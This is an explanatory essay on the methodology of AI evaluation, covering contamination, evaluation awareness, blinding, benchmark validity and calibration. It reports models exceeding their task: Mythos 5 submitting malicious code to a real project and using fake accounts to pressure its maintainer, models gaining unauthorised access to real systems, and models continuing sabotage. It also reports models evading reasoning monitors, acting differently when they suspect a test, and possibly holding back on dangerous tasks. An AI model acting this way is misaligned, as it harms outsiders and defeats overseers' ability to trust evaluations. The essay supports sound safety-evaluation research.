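To detect contamination, evaluators can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data. LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, has shown clear drops in scores after that point. If the later problems were harder, every model should start to do worse at the same date. If one model's scores drop in January and another's in June, each just after its own training data end, contamination is a much better explanation. The drop can vanish when a language model rewrites the same problems, so an evaluator who uses only altered questions and sees no drop cannot conclude that the model never saw the originals.

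*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which does not depend on dates. It adds examples from the data set being tested to the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. These examples usually raise the model's confidence on unfamiliar material but may lower it on material from its training data.

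Keeping test questions private helps prevent contamination, but blinding the scorers does not help once the model has learned the answers. Preregistration also helps if the plan specifies which models are eligible based on their training cutoff dates. Thomas and colleagues recommend filing a plan and waiting for the next model, but that model may have trained on the questions and answers if the plan includes them. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the questions.

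### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a safety test in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may behave worse because it concludes that its surroundings are simulated and its actions would harm nobody.

Evaluators often look for signs of awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They can also ask the model what the exercise was for, or look for a pattern in its internal activity. These methods can give very different results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether models would attack outsiders during a simulated cybersecurity exercise. In 2% of runs, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that this was an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as intended. When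 the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Neither figure is necessarily the true rate of recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, and asking about a task's purpose may itself suggest that the task is a test.

A second language model often judges whether the reasoning shows awareness of being tested, so the measured rate depends on that judge too. Notes from the project *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* warned that rates from different judges are not strictly comparable. The project's published post uses the same judge for every stage of training. It also cites a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that newer models with public weights more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured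 safety.

Test awareness may be most common in the tests whose results it distorts most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

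OpenAI found a similar problem in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If awareness improves behaviour in tests, an equal score from a more aware model is weaker evidence that it will behave equally well in use. If a model's reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, evaluators will also find it harder to measure awareness by reading it.

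### Replaying a real incident

Järviniemi and colleagues work at UK AISI, and their study followed an incident there in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

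The researchers recreated the situation without internet access. They resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information to it that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope. Asking the model for its judgment would therefore have been a poor test of how it would act.

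They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
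| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 mainly cited the limits of its task or the harm, but newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' better behaviour to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

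Suppose that a newer model still attacked in 60% of the runs in which it did not recognise the test, and never attacked when it did. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. Recognition in 80% of runs would leave an attack rate of 12%. Awareness would therefore have to be almost universal to account for the whole improvement. Such widespread awareness is possible, since the gap between Mythos 5's 2% and 45% suggests that much recognition goes unstated.

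To settle the matter, researchers would have to change only a model's awareness of being tested. Comparing runs with and without stated awareness is not enough, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also differ in how tempting or difficult the attack is. Researchers could try suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising tests, but they would have to show that this did not also change how the model weighs harm.

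The same doubt applies to an earlier UK AISI test. Researchers gave models a task where sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing.

### Keeping the subject uninformed

In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug and who a placebo, an inactive treatment that looks the same. Blinding the assessors resembles blind analysis in physics. Patients need blinding too, because those who expect to get better may report fewer symptoms or take better care of themselves.

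Patients in a blinded medical trial normally know they are taking part, but not which treatment they are getting. If being in a trial changes their behaviour, it should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison remains fair. A comparison of two AI models is unfair if one recognises the test more often than the other, just as a trial would be if one group could identify its drug by taste. Evaluators therefore have to hide the fact that the models are being tested, which medical researchers seldom try to do.

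They could measure how well they had hidden it. Suppose that they mix equal numbers of test and real transcripts, and that the best possible detector labels a share A of them correctly. If the model responds in the same way to the same input, the rate of any behaviour can differ between test and use by at most

2A − 1

If A is 50%, the detector does no better than chance, and the rates of misbehaviour in the test and in real situations must be equal. If A is 55%, a model that never misbehaved in the test could still misbehave in as many as 10% of comparable real situations. To keep the possible difference below 1 percentage point, A must be below 50.5%. Measuring even one detector's accuracy to within half a point takes about 38,000 transcripts. The limit also holds only if A is the accuracy of the best possible detector, which may be better than any the evaluators have, and the model under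 test might also be better than the evaluators' detectors at recognising the test.

The real transcripts must also involve the same kind of situation as the test. Companies have plenty of transcripts of ordinary coding requests, but few in which a model could have resisted shutdown or helped with a serious attack. Evaluators can therefore make a test of everyday behaviour much more realistic than a test of rare, dangerous behaviour.

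Replaying real requests is a promising way to test everyday behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulating the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. But if the model takes new actions during a replay, the test has to simulate their results, which may look fake. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models.

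More realistic tests could also make models more likely to mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's first search for tests with internet access, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained one of the four incidents. In UK AISI's replay, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. If models come to expect convincing simulations, they may dismiss real warning signs in the same way.

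Blind analysis does not address evaluation awareness, because it hides the result from the analyst but the model can still recognise the test. A look-elsewhere correction does not help either, since the error is not due to chance. Preregistration helps with one part of the problem, deciding what to do with runs in which the model recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of most of their replay results because its awareness of the simulation was too high. That was reasonable, but an evaluator who can see the attack rates could use the same argument to remove an unwelcome result. A preregistered plan could set the limit on awareness and require separate attack rates for runs with and without signs of it.

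### No theory predicts a harmless score

In the broad CDF search at Fermilab, physicists used established theory to predict how many collisions of each kind they should see. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for predicting how many questions about viruses or computer networks a harmless model should answer correctly.

Comparing a model's score with random guessing tests only whether the model was guessing. Suppose a model gets 35% on 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing would give 25% on average, so the score is 4.6 sigma above chance. The model was almost certainly not just guessing, but it might still know less than an undergraduate. A comparison with experts or with an earlier model is a better measure of its relative skill, but it still does not establish how much the model would help someone cause harm.

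A test's questions may not require the skill it is named after. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks from features such as the words and word pairs in each question. Although these classifiers cannot reason, they did well on several benchmarks. Some language models also did better on the questions the classifiers answered correctly. These models may have been following irrelevant cues, as the horse Clever Hans did, but the pattern was not consistent enough to be sure.

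Safety research can measure the wrong thing in a similar way. König and colleagues give the example of tests for whether a model leaks private data. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often train a finished model on the private data several times instead. In ordinary training, a model may see each document only once. Repetition makes the model memorise much more, so these tests tend to overestimate leaks. Such a test could be precise and blind and still give a poor estimate of the risk from ordinary training.

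Running more benchmarks adds less information than their number suggests. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimates how many different things a set of benchmarks measures. The formula is equivalent to

effective number = 1 / average squared correlation

where the average covers every pairing of benchmarks, including each one with itself. Twelve benchmarks that ranked models identically would count as one, and 12 unrelated ones would count as 12. For the better half of the models on a set of 12 real benchmarks, the effective number was 4.8. Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two groups put different models first. Some of those changes must reflect near-ties between the leading models, so the result says little about models that are far apart. But it does show that the choice of benchmarks can decide the winner,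 and adding more questions to the same benchmarks would not settle which choice is right.

Models can also give a different impression on real work than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. One research group's work is a narrow sample of jobs, and its standard is a matter of judgment, but someone did need these tasks done. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that tests of AI research ability cover mostly narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder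 to measure.

A look-elsewhere correction cannot supply the missing prediction. Blinding can stop evaluators from choosing tasks that favour a particular model, but the tasks may still be the wrong ones. Preregistration can help somewhat more if evaluators write down what each range of scores would mean and what evidence from real use would show that the test was misleading. That would make it harder for them to reinterpret a disappointing score, but their original interpretation could still be wrong.

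### Calibration and independent tests

A physicist could reply that physics has unknown errors too, since background predictions are sometimes wrong and instruments have faults that nobody suspects. Physicists deal with these errors by calibrating instruments with known signals and by repeating important measurements with different equipment, as a neighbouring experiment did when OPERA's clock was faulty.

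AI evaluators can test whether an audit finds a fault they have planted in a model. They can also pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that seems to need the same skills. A model that solves the harmless version and fails the dangerous one may be refusing or holding back, rather than lacking the ability. Pairing tasks this way resembles how physicists check their background predictions in data where they expect no signal.

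Calibration is less reliable for AI because the model used for calibration may not behave like the model being tested. Physicists calibrate a detector with electrons identical to those they later measure. A model trained to hide an ability may hide it more clumsily, or more skilfully, than one that learned to do so by accident. A calibration can also become outdated. Mythos 5 rarely described one scenario as an alignment test, but later Claude models did much more often. Evaluators would therefore need to recalibrate the scenario for each new model.

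Separate tests help only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each of ten tests has a typical systematic error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, averaging the ten scores reduces the typical error to about 1.6 points. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it falls only to about 3.7, and adding more tests can't bring it below about 3.5. AI tests often share sources of error, because their authors draw on the same public material, build similar artificial scenarios and use the same few models as judges. The best second test is therefore a different kind of test, such as a trial in which people try to complete a task with and without the model's help.

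Evaluators can also check a test's predictions against what happens in use. If a test predicts one failure in 1,000 coding sessions and careful monitoring finds five, the test underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about five, and evaluators can adjust it before testing the next model. This works for failures that are fairly common, visible and not too harmful. Evaluators can't wait for a mass-casualty attack to find out whether a test for that danger was accurate. For such dangers, they have to rely on planted faults, harmless tasks of similar difficulty and supervised trials with people, and judge how closely these resemble the real threat.
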